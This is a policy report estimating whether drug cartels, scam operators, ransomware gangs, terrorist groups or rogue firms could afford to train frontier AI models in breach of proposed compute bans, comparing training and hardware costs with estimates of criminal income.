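# Whether criminal and non-state groups could fund and run frontier-scale AI training

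## The question, the groups and what a ban would forbid

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are trained on thousands of specialised computer chips, so most proposals to halt the technology would cap the computation anyone may use to train a new model and track the chips that could do it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one such proposal in the US Congress, a bill to ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that beats humans at most mental tasks) and pause work on the most advanced systems (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The same month, Huamani reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that several heads of AI companies favoured a coordinated slowdown, while others resented the idea that their companies could not ensure safety alone.

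One objection to any such ban is that criminals would ignore it. Drug cartels, terrorist organisations and crooked companies already break laws. If they can secretly train frontier models (those among the most capable in existence at a stated date), a ban might leave them as the only ones doing so. Whether they can depends mostly on money, chips, electricity and skilled people, and a good deal is known about all four.

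### The argument and the usual reply

The objection has the shape of the American slogan about outlawing guns, that only outlaws will then have them. Spelled out, it runs:

1. A ban on training frontier models binds only the people who obey it.
2. Some of the people who do not obey it can train frontier models anyway.
3. So a ban hands the lead to the worst actors.

Almost by definition, only the obedient comply with a ban, but a ban also hinders people who break it, since suppliers refuse to sell to them and police seize their equipment. The slogan's conclusion depends mainly on the empirical claim that outlaws can train frontier models. Even if that claim is true, the slogan omits two conditions its conclusion needs. The outlaws must finish training before anyone stops them, and their model must be better than what everyone else already has, because a ban on new training does not delete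 the old models.

Nora Belrose made a careful version of the argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Belrose expected a pause to push AI research underground and towards countries with looser rules. Illegal labs would start up in countries that had paused and, to avoid detection, train remotely on hardware in countries that had not. These labs would presumably care much less about safety than legal ones. Enforcement would also get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller.

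These illegal labs consist of AI researchers using somebody else's data centre, not cartels, and they can operate only while some country outside the pause has hardware to offer. Belrose openly assumed there would be such a country, thinking a worldwide pause very unlikely and the global authority needed to enforce one dangerous in itself. The essay therefore gives a decent reason to expect some training to escape a partial ban, but no reason to think a gang could train a frontier model under a worldwide one. Extending the objection to cartels and terrorists would require a separate argument.

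Defenders of a ban usually answer that the right comparison is enriched uranium, not guns. A gun is cheap and easy to hide, whereas enriching uranium for a bomb takes a plant full of centrifuges, which governments watch for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases a draft treaty on this kind of reasoning. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants superintelligence stopped. It argues that governments can verify limits on training because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development needs thousands of them. Much of its text borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. That treaty's failures fit the defenders' answer fairly well, because the draft lists four countries that acquired nuclear weapons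 outside it (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) and no gangs or insurgencies.

Scher and colleagues single out countries that stay outside their agreement, and secret state-backed projects in countries that have signed, as those that might defeat it. They do not mention criminals in that discussion. They see some risk that private citizens could assemble an illegal cluster from loose chips, and they ask governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales. They expect few loose chips to remain once governments have registered the rest.

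The uranium comparison has two weaknesses, though. First, the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as methods improve, while physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs. The central worry in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is that more actors become able to violate an agreement as the computation requirement shrinks. Second, a finished model is a computer file, which a thief can copy. The reply is therefore strongest against a group that starts from nothing, and it will weaken as methods improve.

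### How a model is trained

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment. An algorithm then calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After trillions of fragments, the network can write fluent prose and working code. Engineers do not program this behaviour directly, and they cannot easily determine it by inspecting the weights.

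Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the network learns general patterns from very large amounts of data. Post-training then gives the model particular skills and behaviour, such as following instructions or reasoning through a problem before answering. Some developers then publish the model's weights. Anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model, and so can start at post-training and skip pretraining, which is usually the most expensive stage.

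All these adjustments are arithmetic, so the size of a training run can be measured by counting its floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each one is a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per weight for every fragment of text. A network with 100 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion fragments, would need about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, where 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24.

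Chips vary in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. The coarser 8-bit format doubles that speed. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. The MIRI authors assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. The doubling and the halving cancel out, leaving about 10^15 useful operations per second for each H100. At that rate, 16 chips reach about 10^22 operations in a week and 10^24 in two years.

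### What the proposed bans would forbid

The MIRI draft is the strictest of the detailed proposals and would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10^22, anyone could train freely. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, and the draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. It does so because between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of those have open weights. According to the draft, governments cannot stop people from running these models but could stop people from changing them much.

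Limits on computation are hard to police directly, so the draft also limits chips. Within 120 days governments would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. Chips in different rooms count as one cluster if fast links join them or they work on the same job. An owner who stayed just under the limit would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the draft relies on that delay as a deterrent.

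Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate other proposals, which are far more permissive. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, set the prohibition at 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25. According to Stan, the Sanders and Casar bill would pause work on systems that used 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department has staff and rules. The last column of the table applies MIRI's assumptions about chip speed to all of these proposals.

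| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Approval or licence needed above | H100s needed to reach the prohibited level in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | about 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | about 1,200 |
| Sanders and Casar bill | 10^25 FLOP (a pause) | – | about 1,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 120,000 |
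| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 120,000 |

Miotti and Aguirre also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second respectively. These caps work like MIRI's 16-chip rule but are set much higher. A cluster just under Miotti's cap, roughly 10,000 H100s, would need about three years to perform 10^27 operations.

Whether a cartel could break the ban therefore depends on how strict the ban is. Breaking the strictest ban takes about a thousandth of the hardware needed to break the loosest. It also gains the group much less, since a training run slightly over 10^24 operations is smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3. The MIRI paper still sets a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same computation.

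The cap on unregistered chips would not stop a group from exceeding the post-training limit of 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and need no registration. By the same arithmetic, a group using them to train a downloaded model further would pass the limit in about 73 days without appearing on any register. It would still be breaking the law, and whistleblowers or chip dealers might give it away.

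### Three meanings of "frontier"

People who argue about outlaws and frontier AI are often talking about different targets.

The hardest goal for an outlaw group is to keep pace with a frontier that is still advancing. If only some countries stop frontier training, developers elsewhere carry on, and the group has to match their spending year after year. The frontier would keep advancing under a US law with no foreign counterpart, and also under the partial pause that Belrose had in mind.

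Under a worldwide ban that holds, the leading developers stop, so an outlaw needs only to pass the level at which the ban froze progress, and can take as long as it can stay hidden. A group that passed that level would own the best model in the world, as the "only outlaws" argument requires. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how waiting affects a pause between two rival powers. As computing power grows, a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the other side has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can last 18.9 months, and longer if monitoring gets cheaper. That figure does not apply to a gang, which would start much further back than a country, but growing computing power would also reduce the time a gang needs to reach the frozen level.

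A terrorist group might instead want a fixed dangerous capability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a pathogen, or enough skill in hacking to take down a power grid. It would not need to lead anyone to get this. If the capability lies below the frozen level, existing models already have it, and the group would be foolish to train its own when it could download, steal or trick one. If the capability lies above that level, the group has to surpass everything the leaders ever built, with nobody ahead to imitate. Superintelligence lies above it. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no public model comes close to that.

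Loose arguments often confuse these targets. Small teams can reproduce many of last year's models for a fraction of the price, which is evidence about reaching fixed capabilities, but it does not follow that small teams can take the lead.

### Who might try

Criminal groups aim to make money. They include drug cartels, ransomware gangs (which lock a victim's computers and demand payment) and online fraud networks. Some are rich, but they have little reason to train a model if they can rent or steal one that meets their needs.

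Armed and terrorist groups fight for political or religious ends. A few hold territory where they could put a data center, but their enemies could bomb it.

A rogue firm is a company that trains models in breach of a ban without its government's consent, like the underground labs in Belrose's essay. Unlike a cartel, such a firm may have been an ordinary AI business the year before, with its own chips, engineers and electricity contract. Belrose also predicted that legal labs would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. A company that does this by training just under the limit may defeat the ban's purpose, but it is not breaking the ban.

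*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Companies have a lot to lose from that. Cartel leaders already risk long sentences for their current crimes, so another 20 years would probably not change their plans much. If the law deters anyone, it should be the companies, which are also the group best placed to break it.

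Secret state projects are a separate question, because a government can pay for a data centre out of its military budget and keep the police away from it, so the ordinary limits on criminals hardly apply. Groups that a state shelters are harder to classify. A company whose government ignores what it does is still a rogue firm if it buys its own chips and pays its own staff. Once the government supplies the chips and the power station, the company is a state project, even if it is nominally private.

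## What it costs to develop a frontier model

Most of the cost of a training run is chip time, which can be estimated from the number of operations. Denain and Wu (2026) use the standard formula for this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry.

> cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

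The part in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour (3,600 seconds). Dividing the size of the run by that number gives the chip-hours, and multiplying the chip-hours by the hourly rent gives the cost.

An H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 35% utilisation, it performs about 1.25 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 800,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that run costs about $1.6 million, and a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million.

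| Size of final training run | H100-hours | Rent at $2 an hour | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.8 million | $1.6 million | about 330 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 8 million | $16 million | about 3,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 80 million | $160 million | about 33,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 800 million | $1.6 billion | about 330,000 |

These chip counts are nearly three times those implied by MIRI's more optimistic assumptions, under which a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost only about $560,000. A skilled team might meet those assumptions, but 35% utilization is a safer guess for a group without much practice, and even that may be too high. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and links between chips.

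Utilisation drops further in reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The chips spend much of their time generating the attempts, which uses them less efficiently than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. At 5%, each operation costs seven times as much as in the table.

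Rents have also risen above $2. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A rent of $2.74 would raise every figure in the rent column by 37%. With 15% utilisation and a rent of $3, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $5.6 million. The table therefore understates costs for late 2026, perhaps by a factor of two or three, but this matters little because its rows differ by factors of ten.

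### Checking the formula against a real model

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours to train and cost $490 million. At 35% utilisation, that many hours would yield about 3 × 10^26 operations, which falls between the last two rows of the table.

Epoch reached the $490 million in two ways. The first multiplies the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20, so it was bound to agree with a calculation that uses $2. The second, a better check, starts from the purchase price of the chips, estimates their useful life, assigns part of the price to Grok 4 based on how much of that life its training used, and adds the electricity. This also gives $490 million. The weak point is the number of hours, which Epoch extrapolated from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and from xAI's often vague public statements.

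The largest training runs of 2026 have probably cost more than Grok 4's $490 million. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of 45 models that were among the ten largest training runs of their time. The cost of a final training run at the frontier had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), and they expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. One more year of growth at that rate from Grok 4's cost would put a frontier run at about $1.2 billion in mid-2026. This figure is extrapolated from an uncertain estimate and could easily be off by a factor of two.

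This trend concerns the price of staying at the frontier. An outlaw with a fixed target faces a bill that shrinks every year.

### Why an outlaw pays more than the rental price

The price of $2 an hour applies only if somebody will rent out the chips. Under a ban, cloud companies would have to refuse to host illegal training, and a customer who wants thousands of chips for months is hard to overlook. A group that cannot deceive a cloud company for that long would have to buy its own hardware.

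An H100 chip costs about $25,000, somewhat less than the roughly $31,000 implied by the MIRI paper's price for sixteen. The chips run in servers, and thousands of servers need a fast network to work on one model. The servers and network roughly double the price, to about $50,000 a chip, so 10,000 H100s cost about $0.5 billion and 100,000 cost about $5 billion.

Two other prices suggest that this is about right. The DGX H200, a server with eight H200 chips (a slightly newer version of the H100), sells for about $450,000, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* That comes to about $56,000 a chip, before the cost of networking the servers together. Epoch AI puts the hardware in the largest AI data centres at $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $30 a watt. In the Grok 4 estimate, an H100 with its share of the other equipment draws at most about 1,400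 watts, which would put its cost at about $43,000. This second comparison is only a rough check, because those data centres mostly hold newer chips.

Epoch adds $14 billion per gigawatt for land, the building, and the electrical and cooling equipment. By the same arithmetic, that is about $20,000 per chip, or $200 million for 10,000 chips. A group that took over a suitable building could avoid part of this cost.

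Buying hardware at $50,000 per H100 costs as much as renting an H100 for 25,000 hours, or almost three years, at $2 an hour. A 100-day run uses only 2,400 hours per H100, so buying hardware for a single run costs about ten times as much as renting it. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, buying would cost $1.7 billion and renting $160 million.

For a lawful developer that will use its chips for years, owning them is cheaper than renting. Cottier and colleagues got costs about twice as high when they priced training at cloud rents as when they charged each run for wear on the developer's own hardware. A group operating illegally could lose its chips to a police raid, and the sooner it expects one, the fewer months it has over which to spread the purchase price. Epoch AI estimates that owning a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts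 only three years. A group that expected a raid within 18 months would have to assume an even shorter life, and so a higher annual cost.

A patient group could buy fewer chips and run them for longer. Ten thousand H100s provide about 88 million chip-hours a year, enough to match the computing used to train Grok 4 in 2.8 years. The result could be a frontier model only if the frontier did not advance in that time, and the group would have to hide 10,000 chips for almost three years. The final training run would also take up all of the chips' time, leaving none for the other work that uses most of developers' computing.

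### The final run is the smaller part of the bill

Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates synthetic data (training text that other models write) and trains some models that it never releases. Companies rarely disclose how much of their computing goes to this work. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of that went to final training runs for models it released, such as GPT-4.5.

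Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, then listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research computing. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu worked out how much of this the final runs would have cost and compared all three companies:

| Company | Research computing in a year | Share spent on final training runs | Implied cost of final runs |
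|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

For the two Chinese companies, the totals come from the listing documents but the shares are estimates. Denain and Wu listed the models each company had released, shifting the window one quarter later because a developer pays for computing some months before a release. They took the FLOP for each model mainly from Epoch's database and converted it into dollars with the formula. They did not know the true utilisation or rent, so they drew both at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times to get a spread of results. Each draw applied one utilisation and one rent to every model, so any errors in these values shift all the models' estimates in the same direction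 and do not average out.

The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain. About 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share spent on final runs to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the cost of Hailuo research from the total. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing suppliers, not the company's own machines, so its true share for final runs is probably a little below 12.3%.

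They also measured spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more during research, while engineers fix bugs and restart failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Even so, these companies' total research computing cost about four to ten times as much as their final runs. A developer that spent in the same proportions would need $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion at cloud prices to produce a model with a final run of 10^26 FLOP, compared with the table's $160 million for the final run alone.

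An outlaw group might not need to do as much research, though. Much of the research goes into finding out what works, and a latecomer can learn a good deal of that from publications, rumours or studying a finished model. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore spend a larger share of their computing on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction, and it also had help from distillation. According to Anthropic, it collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude models. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter, which seems right.

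How much a group could save also depends on what it is trying to build. A group reproducing a model from a year or two ago can copy methods others have already tested, so its total cost might not be far above that of the final run. A group trying to get past a frozen frontier has nobody to copy and would have to pay for its own failures, so OpenAI's ratio is the better guide to its total cost.

### What the leaders and the fast followers spend

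Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now publishes detailed accounts because it is preparing to sell shares. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This is a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

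OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI separately estimates, from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres, that they have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips. A criminal or non-state group with 10,000 H100s would have less than 1% of that computing power.

Part of this money pays for answering users' questions, which a criminal or non-state group could skip. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses came to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Less than a third of that went to serving customers, and most went to research (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). If research took about $6 billion and Anthropic spent a tenth of it on final training runs,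 as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs cost about $600 million over the six months. That total would cover every model the company was finishing, so the final run for the largest could have cost several hundred million dollars.

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion worth of computing on short-term contracts in the third quarter, and said in its filing that this "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A lawful company with good credit can avoid the premium by signing long contracts, but a secret project could hardly sign a multi-year contract for illegal training. If it found a supplier at all, it would probably pay short-term prices or more.

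Nobody expects a gang to spend like Anthropic. The fast followers, developers that reach a capability some months after the leaders, are a more reasonable comparison. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
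| Staff | 2,900, including all other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The Anthropic column comes from press reports of the company's own projections, and Epoch calls it somewhat speculative. The other two columns come from the listing documents. The MiniMax column is slightly puzzling, because $142 million for nine months is a little more than the $141 million that Denain and Wu report for twelve. Z.ai spent $183 million of the year's $216 million in the last six months, so the annual figure understates its rate of spending by mid-2025.

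Anthropic's research computing in 2025 cost 19 to 29 times as much as either follower spent in a year. The followers built competent models but did not take the lead, so their budgets are a fair measure of what it costs to stay somewhere behind the frontier, not of what it costs to pass it.

MiniMax rents all of its research computing and Z.ai rents most of it, but an outlaw group would have to buy its own. At $2 per chip per hour, $141 million rents about 8,000 H100s running continuously for a year, and $216 million rents about 12,000. Buying that many would cost about $0.4 billion and $0.6 billion, respectively. An outlaw group working as a fast follower would therefore need around 10,000 H100s, costing about half a billion dollars, before it could train anything. It could use the chips for as long as it kept them, so its second year of research would be much cheaper than the first.

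### Staff and data

Older models give a rough idea of how the cost divides between machines and people. Cottier and colleagues examined GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Research staff pay, including shares, accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs. Chips, servers and networks made up 47% to 67%, and electricity the remaining 2% to 6%.

Staff at the two Chinese companies cost about $64 million a year at MiniMax and $144 million at Z.ai. These figures include salespeople and administrators, and a secret project would need fewer of them. They also include pay in shares. Shares in an illegal company would be very hard to sell, so a criminal employer would have to pay more of the wage in cash, and would probably have to pay extra for the risk of prison.

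Data costs are harder to isolate. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, and an outlaw group would not worry about copyright. Denain and Wu already count the generation of synthetic data as research computing. Any data that MiniMax or Z.ai bought from outside suppliers presumably falls under "other costs" in Epoch's table, along with expenses such as marketing and rent. If so, MiniMax spent at most $86 million on purchased data in nine months and Z.ai at most $48 million in six, though the real amounts could be far smaller. Specialist material for post-training, such as worked solutions by doctors or programmers, would be harder for an outlaw group to get than web text, because it would have to hire the specialists without telling them what they were working for.

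A group that wanted a single text model could spend less than either company, since both sell several products and MiniMax's most expensive known model makes videos. A run just above 10^24 FLOP, enough to break the strictest ban, would take 100 days on 330 H100s, which the group could buy for about $17 million. Matching a fast follower's research for a year would cost about $0.5 billion for hardware and perhaps $100 million for staff. To pass the leaders as they stood in 2026, the group would probably need to spend around $1 billion at cloud prices on the final run and several times that on research. It would probably also need a way to buy hardware that the leaders mostly rent or finance with borrowed money.

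## How much money criminal and armed groups could spend

We can compare criminal wealth with three prices from the cost estimates: $16 million to rent the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP, $0.5 billion for a fast follower's 10,000 H100s, and $5 billion for 100,000 H100s. Newspapers often put drug cartels' income at tens of billions of dollars a year, so even the highest price can look affordable.

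Most of those headline figures are turnover, meaning everything a group takes from its customers or victims. Profit is what remains after the group pays for supplies, wages, bribes, weapons and money laundering. Many people have a claim on that profit, so the money available to invest is only the part that one leader, or a few people who trust each other, could put into a new project without underfunding the existing business. Outsiders can estimate turnover by counting drug shipments or ransom payments, but they rarely see a group's accounts, so estimates of profit and investable money involve a good deal of guesswork.

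### Mexican drug cartels

The best-documented estimate of cartel income comes from *Crime-related illicit financial flows* (2023), published by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). It estimates that sales of cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine from Mexico into the United States brought in an average of $12.1 billion a year between 2015 and 2018, with a range of $8 billion to $17 billion. Mexico earned about as much from agricultural exports in those years.

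UNODC still used the figure in its 2025 World Drug Report, according to Vallarta Daily's *Mexico’s drug cartels generate over $12 billion annually*, but it is out of date. About 40% of it came from heroin. U.S. heroin seizures then fell by more than 77% between 2020 and 2024, while fentanyl seizures rose by nearly 250%, according to the U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment*. UNODC's total excludes fentanyl and income from other crimes such as extortion and fuel theft. Fortune (2026) reported that a single fuel-theft ring allegedly earned the Jalisco cartel tens of millions of dollars a year.

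Other figures are much higher. IBTimes UK cites estimates of $19 billion to $29 billion a year from drug sales to the United States alone. The International Narcotics Control Board, another UN body, believes Mexican cartels launder about $25 billion a year, according to Vallarta Daily. A US State Department official put the figure at $44 billion, according to Riviera Maya News' *U.S. Targets $44B Cartel Money Laundering in Mexico*. The amount laundered can exceed the amount earned because the same dollars can pass through more than one scheme.

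The cartels spend little on drug supplies compared with what they earn. UNODC estimated that Mexican traffickers brought in $4.5 billion a year from cocaine and sent about $338 million abroad to pay for it. But the $12.1 billion is gross income, before expenses, and much of it goes to paying people. The cartels employed between 160,000 and 185,000 people in 2022, by an estimate in the journal *Science* that Mexico News Daily's *Study identifies crime groups among Mexico’s biggest employers* summarises. Paying 175,000 people $10,000 a year would cost $1.75 billion, before any bribes, weapons or laundering fees.

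The *Science* study also drew on data about 150 separate cartels. Splitting $12.1 billion equally would give each about $80 million in revenue, and splitting the $44 billion figure would give each about $290 million. The Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels take in far more than the rest, but neither has a single treasury. According to Mexico News Daily's *What is a cartel?*, two factions of the Sinaloa cartel are fighting each other. The Mexican military killed Jalisco's leader in February 2026, and Urben (2026) told a US Senate caucus that American pressure was hurting the cartels' revenue.

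If one cartel took a third of the $12.1 billion and its leaders could freely invest a tenth of that, they would have about $0.4 billion a year. Using the $44 billion estimate instead, they would have about $1.5 billion. Both fractions are generous guesses, and a tenth is probably too high for an organisation at war with itself. On these assumptions, a leading cartel could easily afford $16 million and could reach $0.5 billion with at most a year or two of saving. Reaching $5 billion would take more than three years of saving on the highest estimate and about twelve on UNODC's.

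### Scam compounds and the Prince Group

The strongest evidence that a criminal can control billions of dollars comes from Cambodia. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running a chain of scam compounds (Department of Justice, *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*). These compounds are guarded sites, many of them in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers defraud strangers online, usually by befriending them and then recommending a fake investment. Prosecutors also sought forfeiture of about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion and already held by the US government, in the largest forfeiture action in the department's history.

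These are allegations, and Chen was at large when prosecutors announced them. If they are true, Chen personally held the private keys (the secret codes that control a bitcoin wallet), so he had no cells or factions to share the money with. Expenses had also already been paid, so he could have invested the whole $15 billion, which is three times the highest of the three prices.

Bitcoin's price moves so much that a fortune held in it is hard to budget with. Britain holds 61,245 bitcoin that it seized after a fraud in China, and they were worth $5.1 billion in October 2026 (Daodu, 2026, *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin*). At that price the Prince Group coins would fetch about $10.6 billion, nearly a third less than the $15 billion they were worth a year earlier. Price rises probably also explain much of that $15 billion, since Americans reported losing $5.8 billion to all cryptocurrency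 investment fraud in 2024.

The Prince Group case is an extreme outlier. Three months earlier, the US Secret Service had made what was then the largest seizure connected with this kind of scam, $225 million, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). A scam operator with $225 million could pay for a 10^25 run many times over, but could buy fewer than half the chips of a fast follower. The British hoard is the only other one here close to $5 billion. Nobody knows how many more exist, because the public learns of a hoard only when the authorities find it.

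### Ransomware gangs and cryptocurrency thieves

Ransomware victims worldwide paid $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025, according to figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces payments on public cryptocurrency ledgers, cited in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Chainalysis says the 2025 total may eventually exceed $900 million as it identifies more of the gangs' wallets. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) points out that such totals are probably too low, because tracing companies report only what they can prove with more than 99% accuracy. Still, the U.S. Treasury got a similar figure from reports by financial institutions, which covered about $2.1 billion in ransom payments over the three years to 2024, or about $700 million a year.

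All the world's ransomware gangs combined therefore earn only somewhat more than the price of a fast follower's chips, and each gang earns only part of that total. LockBit, one of the most prolific, extracted over $500 million from more than 2,500 victims. Its core group supplied the software, and affiliates carried out the attacks and split the ransoms with it. According to the 2024 US indictment of LockBit's alleged main developer, he received 20% of the ransoms, or at least $100 million over several years. That would have been enough to pay for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but not to buy 10,000 H100s.

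Theft from cryptocurrency exchanges and investors can pay better. Thieves took more than $3.4 billion in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025). About $2 billion of that went to North Korea, leaving roughly $1.4 billion for all other thieves. Small groups occasionally steal a large sum at once. In August 2024, a network of men in their late teens and early twenties tricked one person out of bitcoin worth over $240 million, according to *Party's over for crypto scammers who went on a spending spree* (Kunzelman, 2026). They bought sports cars and rented mansions, and the FBI arrested the alleged ringleader about a month after the theft.

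Thefts by North Korea's hackers help show how large $5 billion is, although these hackers work for a government and so aren't evidence of what a gang can afford. In October 2026 they took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) reported that Binance had frozen about $3 billion of it by the next day. The FBI has since formally blamed a North Korean unit, according to SecurityWeek's *Tracking & Law Enforcement*. Even the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, by state hackers, left the thieves with less than the price of 100,000 H100s.

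### Armed and terrorist groups

Islamic State was probably the richest terrorist organisation in history when it held large parts of Iraq and Syria. The International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation estimated in *Caliphate in Decline* (2017) that it took in between $970 million and $1.9 billion in 2014. Roughly half came from looting, confiscations and fines, and it could not repeat much of this once it had stripped the cities it captured. By 2016 its income had fallen to $870 million at most. Its income also had to pay for an army and the government of several million people while a coalition of air forces bombed it. If it could have invested a tenth of its 2014 income, it would have had about $100 million to $190 million.

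Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party, has had a steadier income because Iran provides much of it. In 2018, Sigal Mandelker, then a senior US Treasury official, put Iran's funding at more than $700 million a year. Hezbollah spends heavily on fighters, weapons and welfare for its supporters, and Iran would notice if the money went to computer chips instead. If Iran agreed to the change, the AI training would be closer to a state project.

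Taxing the drug trade would not put other insurgents in a higher spending class. UNODC estimated that opiates brought an average of $1.3 billion to $2.2 billion a year into Afghanistan between 2018 and 2021, and $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion into Myanmar between 2018 and 2022. Those sums cover everyone in the trade, including traffickers independent of any armed group.

The table assumes that each organisation with a yearly income can invest a tenth of its turnover. The true share could easily be half or double that, but this would change few of the answers in the last column.

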